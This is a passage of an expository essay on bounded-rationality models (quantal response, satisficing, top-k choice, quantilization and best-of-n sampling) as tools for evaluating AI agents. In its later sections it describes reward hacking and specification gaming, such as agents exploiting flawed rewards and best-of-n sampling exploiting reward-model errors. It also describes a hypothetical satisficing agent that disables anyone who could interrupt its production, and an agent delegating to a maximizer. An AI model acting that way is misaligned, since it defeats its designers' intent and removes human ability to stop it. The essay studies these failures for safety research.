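In a game, the expected payoffs in the softmax formula depend on the other players' choices, which are also noisy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as one in which every player responds noisily, usually by softmax, to the others' actual noisy play. The players' choice probabilities are then a fixed point, meaning that putting them into the formula gives the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one QRE. As lambda grows, QRE approaches Nash equilibrium, and in almost all games with several Nash equilibria, the softmax version selects one of them.

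Matching pennies shows the difference between the two concepts. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other Left or Right, and they have opposite interests. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, used a lopsided version with these payoffs in dollars, the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 |
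| Bottom | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.40 |

Let T be the probability of Top and L the probability of Left. The row player gains 3.20L − 0.40 on average by choosing Top instead of Bottom. The column player gains 0.40 − 0.80T by choosing Left instead of Right.

In the Nash equilibrium both gains must be zero, because a player who strictly preferred one action would always take it, and the other player would exploit that. The column player's gain is zero at T = 1/2, and the row player's is zero at L = 1/8. T depends only on the column player's payoffs. If the $3.20 were $0.80, which makes the game symmetric, the row player would still choose Top half the time, and only the column player's behaviour would change.

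In a QRE the gains go into the softmax formula, which for two options simplifies to

T = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−lambda × (3.20L − 0.40)))

L = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−lambda × (0.40 − 0.80T)))

These equations have no neat algebraic solution, but a spreadsheet will do. Take a lambda of 4 per dollar, guess T, compute the L that follows from it, and then compute the T that follows from that L:

| Guess for T | Resulting L | Resulting T |
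|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 0.838 | 0.253 | 0.838 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

A guess of T = 0.838 leads back to the same value, so in equilibrium the row player chooses Top 84% of the time and the column player chooses Left 25%.

Goeree and colleagues (2005) prove that raising the row player's payoff for Top and Left always makes Top more likely in a QRE of this kind. Suppose the payoff rose but Top did not become more likely. The column player would then choose Left at least as often as before. But a higher payoff for Top, with Left at least as likely, makes Top more attractive, so the row player would choose Top more often, which contradicts the assumption.

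### The laboratory result

Goeree and Holt had 50 students play each version of the game once for money, in randomly matched pairs. Besides the $3.20 version, they ran the symmetric one and one in which the row player's payoff for Top and Left was only $0.44. Each cell gives the percentage of Top, then the percentage of Left:

| Row player's payoff at Top, Left | Nash equilibrium | QRE, lambda = 4 per dollar | Students |
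|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 48, 48 |
| $3.20 | 50, 12.5 | 84, 25 | 96, 16 |
| $0.44 | 50, 91 | 37, 60 | 8, 80 |

The Nash prediction for the row players fails badly in both lopsided games. Row players followed their own payoffs, and column players largely anticipated this. QRE correctly predicts the direction of the shift for both roles, but row players shifted much further than it predicts. At any lambda, its predicted share of Top stays below about 85% in the $3.20 game and above about 35% in the $0.44 game. This is because a higher lambda also makes the column player better at avoiding the outcome the row player wants, which weakens the row player's reason to pursue it.

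This may be partly because the students played only once. QRE assumes that players know how noisy the others are, and beginners can only guess. Goeree and Holt report that the effect persists when people play matching pennies repeatedly, though it is less dramatic in a ten-round version of the same games. For games played once, they suggest models of limited or noisy reasoning about others, a family that includes level-k.

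Another possibility is that dollars are a poor measure of utility. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that QRE with risk aversion explained data from a variety of these games very well. But here risk aversion would widen the gap, because a risk-averse player values the $3.20 less.

### What QRE rules out

Haile and colleagues showed that QRE can fit anything if the noise is unrestricted, in which case its successes prove little. For any game and any pattern of play that gives every action a positive probability, they construct mean-zero noise that makes the pattern a QRE. The noise can even be independent across actions, as long as its distribution can differ between them.

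An evaluator who is free to choose the noise distribution for each option could describe any incompetent agent as a noisy maximizer. In a small example from Goeree and colleagues, an agent chooses between options worth 1 and 2. The better option has no noise. The noise on the worse option is +2 with a probability of 90% and −18 with a probability of 10%, which averages to zero. In 90% of choices, the worse option therefore appears to be worth 3, and the agent picks it.

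The usual softmax assumption, that the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, removes this freedom. How much QRE then rules out depends on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always yields a higher payoff, so QRE with this noise can explain any cooperation rate below 50% but none above it. Goeree and colleagues apply a lambda of 0.4 to an experiment with somewhat different payoffs and get a cooperation rate close to the 20% to 25% that people showed in later rounds. This match is weak support for QRE, because QRE could have matched any other rate below 50% with a different lambda.

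As a more general reply, the 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues defines a regular QRE, which drops the softmax formula and keeps four conditions:

- Every action has some probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- An action becomes more likely if its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

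In the $3.20 game, these conditions require the probability of Top to be above 50% and the probability of Left to be between 12.5% and 50%. These ranges cover 19% of all possible combinations and include the students' 96% and 16%. In the $0.44 game, the conditions allow 20% of the combinations, again including the students' choices. So the data contradict softmax with one shared lambda, but not the broader idea that people choose better actions more often. With separate lambdas, softmax would reproduce the $3.20 result exactly, at about 28 per dollar for the row players and 4.5 for the column players. The row players' lambda would halve if one more of the 25 column players had chosen Left.

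Even the last condition can fail for a believable agent. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent knows the values of the second and third well but has little idea of the first. If the noise in its estimates is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first option and 0.1 for the others, the agent picks the worst option 42% of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues give similar examples and wrote in 2005 that they knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour in people. It seems worth looking for in AI agents that have one unfamiliar tool among several familiar ones.

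Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare several games and assume that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change. Choice probabilities must then shift towards the actions whose expected payoffs rose the most. Another test, for a single chooser, doesn't require payoffs. It checks that removing an option from the menu never makes any remaining option less likely to be chosen. Such tests are expensive with people, but an evaluator can rerun an AI agent on altered menus as often as the budget allows.

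M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, uses neither lambda nor the softmax formula. It requires only that players choose better actions more often, given their beliefs, and that those beliefs rank their actions correctly. The beliefs themselves may be wrong. In the $3.20 game, it allows the same range of play as regular QRE, but the row player no longer has to know how often the column player chooses Left, only to believe that it is more than 12.5% of the time. M equilibrium gives a range of possible behaviour instead of a probability for each action, so it cannot by itself provide an expected score or a failure rate.

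## Satisficing: stopping at a good-enough option

A satisficing agent examines its options one at a time, rather than comparing them all at once as in the softmax formula, so it may never see the best one. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, gave the example of a house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches this aspiration level. Although a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, Simon argued that offers often arrive in sequence, so the seller may have to accept or reject $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more.

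An aspiration level saves work because the agent only has to judge whether each option is good enough, and can stop at the first one that is. Sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 ways. When Simon looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one in two chess positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. Aspiration levels can also spare the agent from weighing one goal against another. A job seeker can set a minimum salary and a minimum standard of climate and take the first job that meets both, without deciding how much money good weather is worth.

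### Setting the aspiration level

Simon suggested that an agent's aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the level makes the agent likely to accept an option eventually. A more persistent agent may keep its level and widen the search. For example, an agent that finds no cheap flight on the first page of results could accept a $400 fare or open the second page.

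The appendix to the paper works out the best level for a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. On each day, the seller should accept any offer above what waiting would bring on average. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, is equally likely to be any value on the ten-option menu, and must be accepted on the last day:

1. The last offer is worth 5 on average, so on day two the seller should accept anything above 5.
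2. That happens 40% of the time, with an average offer of 7.75. Otherwise the seller waits and gets 5 on average. The position at the start of day two is therefore worth 0.4 × 7.75 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.1.
3. On day one, the seller should accept only a 9 or a 10.

An agent that lowers its standards as a deadline approaches may be behaving optimally. Simon doubted that people calculate the optimal standard, because doing so requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers. He thought they start with a high price, watch the offers come in and adjust the price.

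The best level also depends on what it costs to look. If the agent inspects the ten options in random order, without a deadline, a higher level brings a better result but a longer search:

| Aspiration level | Average payoff | Average number of options inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 7.75 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.83 | 1.6 |

If each inspection deducts half a point, the best stopping level is 9. If it deducts between about 1.2 and 1.5 points, the best level is 6. An evaluator who sees an agent stop at a 6 therefore cannot call this a mistake without knowing how many points another inspection would have deducted.

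In a follow-up paper from 1956, Simon argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimize. According to the biologist Nigel Franks, the paper centres on a hypothetical organism foraging for food. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey more than 60 years of research and conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimization when the probabilities are known (risk) but can be highly effective when they are not (uncertainty).

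### The order of search

Suppose a website lists the ten options in this order:

5, 3, 6, 10, 0, 2, 6, 9, 4, 5

An agent with an aspiration level of 6 starts on the left, rejects the 5 and the 3, and takes the 6. It never reaches the 10 next to it. If the same agent starts on the right, it rejects the 5 and the 4 and takes the 9. If the level instead starts at 10 and drops by one after each rejection, an agent starting on the left still requires at least 8 when it reaches the 6, so it moves on and takes the 10.

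If the website never changes the order, the agent with a fixed level takes the same 6 every time. An evaluator could easily mistake this for a preference for the 6 over the 10. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, warn against this inference because a choice made after an incomplete search may only show that the agent did not know about a better option.

When the order of search is unknown and may vary, an evaluator cannot refute satisficing from choices alone, because any choice could come from an agent that would have accepted anything and happened to look at that option first. But an evaluator who controls the order can shuffle it. Shuffling does not change how often a softmax chooser picks each option, whereas a satisficer that reads from the top picks acceptable options more often when they are near the top. An agent that merely favours the first item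 would take it even when it is worthless, but a satisficer with an acceptance level of 6 would not.

### Watching people search

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, recorded how people's choices changed as they searched. New York University students chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. In an ordinary version of the task, with no time limit, they failed to choose the largest sum 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12, or 17% of what they could have earned. With 40 long strings, they failed 65% of the time.

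In another version, 76 students could change their selection at any time in a two-minute round. The experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to always keep the best sum they had found selected. Most switched almost exclusively from smaller sums to larger ones, as people would if they worked out one sum at a time. For each combination of list size and difficulty, Caplin and colleagues found a threshold such that most students stopped early if they had found a sum above it and kept searching if they had not. The threshold was higher for longer lists and for harder sums.

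They also fitted a model in which people look at every option but miscalculate, which is closer to softmax. This model needed large errors to fit the data, and it still predicted better results than students achieved on long lists of hard sums. It also could not explain why students who switched almost always switched to better options. In this task, satisficing explains the mistakes better than noise does. However, the students do not seem to have fine-tuned the level they treated as good enough. An optimal searcher would have lowered that level during each round, because the chance that a later selection would count kept shrinking, but there was no sign that the students did this.

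An AI agent's log often records which pages it opened and in what order, so an evaluator may not need a special payment scheme. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two predictions for such records. First, the agent should choose the last option it examined, unless it examined them all. Second, the value of the best option seen so far should predict whether the agent keeps searching.

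The second prediction helps interpret the behavior of the research agent that quit early after its automated reviewer had rejected its paper. An agent with a fixed aspiration level should stop after a success, so stopping after a rejection does not fit that model unless the agent's level was lower than its reviewer's. The agent's level may instead have fallen during a discouraging search, or the agent may have given up. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could check whether the agent would have accepted the same draft earlier in the project.

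### Choosing from the top k

*Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) defines "good enough" by rank instead of utility. The agent may choose any of its top k options. The value of k can depend on the menu, for example so that the agent may choose anything in the best fifth. If k is 1, the agent always chooses the best option. On the ten-option menu, a k of 4 allows the same choices as an aspiration level of 6.

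Unlike epsilon and lambda, k has no units. Its drawback is that it doesn't measure how many points a mistake loses. Choosing from the top two options loses at most 1 point on this menu, but could lose 10 if the second-best option were worth 0.

Several quite different procedures lead to a top-four choice from ten options:

- **Limited attention.** The agent examines any seven options and takes the best. It has missed at most three, so its choice is at worst the fourth-best.
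- **Satisficing.** The agent takes the first option it finds that belongs to the top four. It must know roughly what is available, like a car buyer who knows which models exist but not which dealer has them.
- **Sampling first.** The agent examines six options to set a standard and takes the first later option that beats all six. If none does, it takes the best of the six. If the top four are all missing from the sample, the next option it examines must be one of them.

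Barberà and colleagues prove that these procedures cannot be told apart using only a record of menus and choices. Given a suitable search order, each procedure can produce any choice from the top four options, but none can produce a choice outside them. The same holds for other values of k if the numbers of options examined change accordingly.

The proof concerns which options an agent ever chooses, not how often. If the order of search is random, the frequencies differ a great deal. With one of the two 6s counted as slightly better than the other, they are:

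| Procedure | Chooses the 10 | Chooses the 9 | Chooses a 6 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 70% | 23% | 7% | 9.50 |
| Satisficing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 7.75 |
| Sampling first | 93% | 6% | 1% | 9.89 |

People rarely face the same menu of options often enough for an evaluator to compare their choices across different orderings, but an evaluator can run an AI agent on a shuffled menu hundreds of times.

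Top-k choice can also be tested without knowing the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent picks B from a menu of A, B and C, and picks A from a menu of A, B and D. If k is 1, the first choice means that it prefers B to A and the second that it prefers A to B, which is a contradiction. If k is 2, each chosen option only has to beat one other option on its menu. The test builds a ranking from the bottom up:

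1. Place the options that the agent never chose, C and D, at the bottom.
2. Look for chosen options that already have enough options below them on every menu from which the agent chose them. For k = 2, one is enough. B has C below it and A has D below it, so both can be placed.
3. Repeat until every option has a place, in which case the data fit, or until no more can be placed, in which case they do not. For k = 1, A and B would each need two options below them, so the test fails at once.

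The smallest k that fits this agent is therefore 2. The number of steps in the test grows only polynomially with the amount of data. A theory that seems simpler, that people always take exactly the second-best option, is much harder to test. The economist Amartya Sen described people who do this, for instance to avoid looking greedy. Barberà and colleagues prove that checking a record for this pattern is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large records.

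### Satisficing equilibrium

Pradelski and Tarbush extend top-k choice to games. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player takes one of their k best responses to what the others actually do. Each player can have a different k. Players do not randomize, so if every k is 1, this is a pure Nash equilibrium.

Many games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player's ranking of their actions is drawn at random for every combination of the other players' moves. With two players and ten actions each, there are 100 possible outcomes. At each one, the chance that both players are best-responding is 1/10 × 1/10, so a game has one pure Nash equilibrium on average. The average is also one for any other number of players and actions. With many players, the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so the probability of having none is about 1/e, or 37%.

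If a single player may take a second-best action, each of the n players adds, on average, one more outcome in which that player takes their second-best action and everyone else best-responds. The mean number of equilibria rises to n + 1, and the probability of having none falls to about e^−(n+1). Pradelski and Tarbush prove that games without an equilibrium become exponentially rare as the number of players grows. These results assume that any player may be the one who settles for second best. If the analyst has to name that player in advance, the mean is only 2 and about 86% of games have an equilibrium.

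The theorem concerns games with many players, but when each player has ten actions, five or six players are enough for most games to have such an equilibrium. An inequality in the proof limits the share of games without one to about 9% for five players and under 2% for six. It gives no useful limit for two players, and some two-player games with ten actions each have no equilibrium even if both players accept any of their top five responses. Each player then rejects half of the 100 outcomes, and the two halves can cover all of them. If both accept their top six, each rejects only 40 outcomes, so at least 20 are acceptable to both and are therefore equilibria.

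These percentages are a poor guide to any particular auction or negotiation, because games that people design are not random draws. Pradelski and Tarbush also prove that an equilibrium in top-two actions exists whenever the players' interests are close enough to a common ranking of outcomes. In their example, firms choose production processes and prefer those that use less congested resources, which guarantees a pure Nash equilibrium. If each firm also prefers to share a process with a particular competitor when congestion is equal, a pure Nash equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, but an equilibrium in top-two actions still exists.

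A concept that allows more equilibria could allow almost any outcome. Pradelski and Tarbush measure its precision as one minus the share of all outcomes that it permits. In a random game, the average number of equilibria is the product of the players' values of k. With two players, ten actions each and a k of 2, the concept permits an average of 4 of the 100 outcomes, for a precision of 0.96. If the players avoid only their worst response, it permits 81 on average, and the precision falls to 0.19. Adding players makes this looser version more precise, because everyone has to avoid their worst response at the same time, but adding actions makes it less precise. With 50 players, it permits an average of about 0.5% of outcomes if each player has ten actions, and 95% if each has 1,000.

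Players can reach a satisficing equilibrium without calculating it. In the paper's model of learning, players occasionally switch to one of their top k responses, but keep their current action if nothing has changed since they last moved. If every player's k is at least 2 and the number of actions is limited, this process settles on a satisficing equilibrium in almost all games with many players.

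To test for satisficing equilibrium, an analyst applies the bottom-up ranking test to the choices a player made against the same moves by the others. Data that fit one k also fit any larger k, so a binary search can find the smallest k that fits, and the procedure still takes polynomial time. The test needs observations of the same players with different sets of available actions, and Pradelski and Tarbush know of no such data set. Experimenters could instead use money to set preferences in a laboratory, but Pradelski and Tarbush judge the action sets in existing experiments too small. In a game with two actions, a k of 2 permits either choice. The theory therefore has no quantitative test yet. The 11–20 game and Double or Dozen would be more suitable because they give each player ten actions.

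### Aspirations as an AI design

Simon suggested that his definitions of rationality might guide the design of computers. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) developed an algorithm for an agent that has targets to meet instead of a score to maximize, in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user chooses several quantities to track and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

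The agent uses a model of its environment to calculate which totals are achievable, then passes its target from one step to the next. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a good situation, where the agent's possible plans earn 2 to 12 on average, or a bad one, where they earn 0 to 6. Before the agent knows which situation it will reach, the achievable range is 1 to 9. A target of 5 is halfway up that range, so the agent aims for the halfway point in whichever situation it reaches, which is 7 in the good one and 3 in the bad one. These average to the target of 5. With several quantities, the algorithm works similarly in more dimensions.

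The guarantee covers only the average, so the fruit buyer could order twenty pieces half the time and none the other half. On the ten-option menu, an agent with a target of exactly 6 could always take the 6, or it could take the 10 in 60% of cases and the worthless option in the rest. Dima and colleagues want to use this freedom to make the agent safer, by adding criteria that steer it towards the more conservative of its acceptable plans.

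Without such criteria, nothing prevents a satisficer from taking extreme actions. An agent told to make at least a million paperclips may accept a plan that disables anyone who could interrupt production, since that plan reaches the target. It may even maximize, because the best option satisfies any achievable "at least" target. Adding an upper limit to the target rules out maximizing the number of paperclips, but it doesn't restrict side effects the user did not think to measure.

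A satisficer is sometimes more dangerous than a maximizer. Suppose the option worth 9 causes serious damage that the score leaves out. A maximizer always takes the option worth 10, so it never causes the damage. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 6 and a random order of search causes it 25% of the time, because the harmful option is one of four it would accept. If the option worth 10 is the harmful one instead, the maximizer causes damage every time and the satisficer still does so 25% of the time. The satisficer's risk depends on how many of the acceptable plans are harmful and how early its search finds them, and an aspiration level doesn't control either of these.

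## Quantilization: sampling from the best fraction of options

A quantilizer also selects options that are good enough, but it chooses among them at random, in proportions fixed in advance. This lets a designer limit how often it does something harmful. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as a safer way to build powerful AI systems. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market that accidentally causes a crash because its utility function leaves crashes out. Because quantilization began as a design rather than an account of how people or machines behave, an evaluator who uses it to describe an existing agent needs separate evidence that it fits.

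A quantilizer needs a utility function, a base distribution and a fraction q. It chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the options by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, keep options until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one would exceed q, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Divide the kept probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw an option.

At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always picks the best option that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

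The base distribution matters as much as q. Suppose again that the best option on the ten-option menu is obscure, with a base probability of 1%, and the other nine have 11% each. With q at 0.4, the top four options have a combined probability of only 34%, so the agent also keeps 6 of the 22 percentage points from the two options valued at 5. Dividing by 0.4 gives the best option a probability of 2.5%. The average value is 6.78, compared with 7.75 for a uniform base distribution.

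### A cap on every probability

Step 3 gives each option at most its base probability divided by q. So for every option,

probability of the quantilizer choosing it ≤ base probability ÷ q

Suppose each option also has a hidden cost, which is never negative and which the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by this cost and adding up over all the options gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected hidden cost of the base distribution ÷ q

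With q at 0.1, the agent therefore causes at most ten times as much hidden damage on average as imitation would. With q at 0.01, the limit is 100 times. The designer needs to know only that options drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, not which options are harmful.

If the option worth 9 causes damage that the score leaves out, a quantilizer with a q of 0.4 and a uniform base distribution picks it 25% of the time, as often as the satisficer that searches in random order. Whichever option was harmful, the quantilizer would pick it at most 10% ÷ 0.4 = 25% of the time, but a satisficer that always looked at the harmful option first would cause the damage every time.

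A quantilizer gives the best option as much probability as the cap allows, then the second-best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. No other rule with the same cap earns a higher average. A rule that exceeds the cap on even one option loses the cost guarantee, because all of the hidden cost might come from that option.

### How the cap differs from an information cost

The information cost behind softmax depends on the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so a softmax agent can make one option far more likely if that option's utility is high enough. Suppose a scoring bug makes one action score 50 points above the others, which are all tied, and the base distribution picks that action once in a million choices. A softmax agent with a lambda of 0.36 multiplies the action's odds by exp(0.36 × 50), or about 66 million, and picks it 98.5% of the time. A quantilizer with q at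 0.1 picks it once in 100,000 choices.

Chi-squared regularization, which penalizes the average ratio itself, lies between these two. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* to make language models less likely to exploit errors in their scores. They point out that a softmax policy's largest ratio can be exponentially large even when its average ratio is modest.

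### Best-of-n sampling

AI developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-n sampling. It draws n responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model, usually a network trained to predict what people prefer. A response can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so the probability of returning it is at most n times its base probability. The same cap applies to a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

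Under that cap, however, best-of-n achieves a lower average utility than a quantilizer. Suppose the utilities of responses from the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and n is 4. The probability that all four draws fall below x is x^4, so the best draw has density 4x^3 and averages 4/5, or 0.80. A quantilizer with q at 1/4 draws evenly from between 0.75 and 1 and averages 0.875. Best-of-4 does worse because in 32% of cases none of its four draws reaches 0.75.

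Best-of-n has a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base distribution than the quantilizer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n's divergence, and in this example the divergence equals that limit. The quantilizer's divergence is log(1/q).

| Rule | Average utility | Largest probability ratio | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
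| Best-of-4 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | 0.875 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.875 | 7 | 1.09 |
| Softmax, lambda = 8 | 0.875 | 8 | 1.08 |

Softmax always has the lowest possible divergence for its average, and best-of-7 almost matches it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n comes similarly close to the theoretical optimum in tests on language models. So although best-of-n has the same cap as the quantilizer, its choices are more like softmax's.

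Best-of-n approximates a quantilizer if it returns a random response from the top fraction of its samples instead of the single best one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, penalize any probability that exceeds M times the base probability. They prove that the best policy under this penalty is to sample from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. To approximate it with M at 4, a developer could draw 100 responses and return a random one of the best 25. Drawing more responses makes the approximation more accurate while keeping the cap at 4 times the base probability, whereas in best-of-n it raises the cap. This recipe is easy to build for single responses, although LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical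 design.

### When the score is wrong

A larger n makes it more likely that the winning response owes its score to an error in the reward model. Suppose a response's true utility equals its score, except that responses in the top 1% of scores are worthless. The average true utility is then:

| n, or 1/q | Best-of-n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
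| 50 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0 |

Both rules improve at first and then get worse, while their average scores keep rising. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer gets nothing because it samples only from the worthless 1%. Best-of-100 sometimes misses that 1% and returns something useful. The cost guarantee still holds but doesn't help, because the base distribution loses about 0.01 to the error and the guarantee allows a loss 100 times as large. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a designer who adjusts q for better performance may see apparent improvements until a sudden failure.

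Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the average true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so once it falls from a peak it does not rise again. They also observed such peaks with small reward models trained on preference labels, some of them deliberately noisy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with 25% label noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, in which performance declined once n exceeded 16.

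One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one by softmax instead of taking the top one. The cap of n still applies, since the choice must be one of the draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the result approaches a softmax choice weighted by the base distribution, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In an artificial test by Khalaf and colleagues, the reward model's scores were wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen lambda earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Their method of choosing lambda needs true rewards for a sample of responses, for example from a more expensive judge.

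Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the ideal n, best-of-n can earn less true reward than the best possible method. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while their chi-squared method did not deteriorate. Sriraman and Block reply that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when measured by win rate, which is how often its response beats one from the base model. The two results are compatible because they use different measures. In a win rate, a slightly worse response and a catastrophic one each count as one loss, so an evaluator worried about rare disasters should prefer the average true reward.

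### Carey's theorems and experiments

The cost guarantee assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only be bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines quantilization without that assumption. It defines true performance as the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and a hidden reward, which it does not. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, whose average hidden reward is at least −k.

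If the hidden reward is never above zero, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. On the ten-option menu, with a uniform base distribution and k at 0.5, this gives:

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 7.75 | 1.25 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 (always the best option) | 10 | 5 | 5 |

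A q of 0.2 has the best guarantee. If the hidden reward can be as high as some positive number c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q. This is because very good demonstrated actions may offset the great harm done by others, and a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones. With c at 1, the guarantee for a q of 0.2 drops from 7 to 3, and the best q becomes 0.6, with a guarantee of 5.3.

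The guarantee fails if the hidden reward has no upper limit. Carey proves that if the reward has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation. If it has neither limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Another theorem covers agents that add an imitation bonus to the score and then take the single best action. Their losses can be arbitrarily large when there are very many actions, because they put all their probability on one action, however rare it is in the demonstrations.

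Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and video games, each with a flawed explicit reward:

| Task | Explicit reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points |

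The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. They earned more true reward than the optimizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball, and Carey notes that it did not strictly apply because the networks saw only a sample of the base distribution and copied it imperfectly. The experiments used small networks and between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

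*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an earlier agent that visits every state and then stays in a random one whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. It does well if few states have false rewards. With a fixed threshold, its choices match those of a satisficer that searches in random order.

### Harmful actions in the base distribution

A quantilizer multiplies the harm in its base distribution. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and all the harmful ones score in the top 1%, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 chooses a harmful action 10% of the time. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to write as a good person would, and using its outputs as the base distribution. It points out that the model may occasionally write as someone who merely believes they are good, or as a deceptive AI posing as a good person.

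The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer will hand its task to a maximizer. A satisficer might do so, since a maximizer would easily reach the aspiration level. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegation is rare in its base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to ensure that the agents it builds are also quantilizers. The protection may be weak for an AI agent that writes software, because programmers routinely run optimization programs.

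### Repeated choices

The cap applies to each choice separately. If an agent makes 15 choices with q = 0.4 and the harm from each adds up, the expected total is still at most 2.5 times that of the base distribution. But some harm requires a particular sequence, such as 15 lines of code that are dangerous only in combination. That sequence can become 2.5^15, or about 930,000, times as likely.

Quantilizing the whole plan at once restores the original cap, but the agent then gets less utility. Suppose it makes two choices, each with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q is 1/8. Quantilizing each choice separately gives an average utility of 0.94 per choice and allows some pairs of actions to become 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair gives 0.83 per choice and limits the increase to 8 times. The difference is far greater for language models, where even a q of 0.9, applied separately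 to each of 1,000 tokens, would allow some texts to become more than 10^45 times as likely.

### An optimizer with a few bits

A quantilizer may also be less different from an optimizer than it seems. Picking one of 1,024 possibilities takes 10 bits of information. A quantilizer with q at 1/1,024 should therefore perform about as well as a perfect optimizer whose answer can be only log2(1/q) = 10 bits long. The argument works in both directions:

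- Give the optimizer a fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. One of the first few thousand probably belongs to the best 1/1,024, and the optimizer can name its position with slightly more than 10 bits.
- Suppose the base distribution generates strategies from random bits, so that every strategy with a 10-bit description has a probability of at least 1/1,024. The best of these strategies, together with any better ones, then fills the top 1/1,024, so the quantilizer does at least as well.

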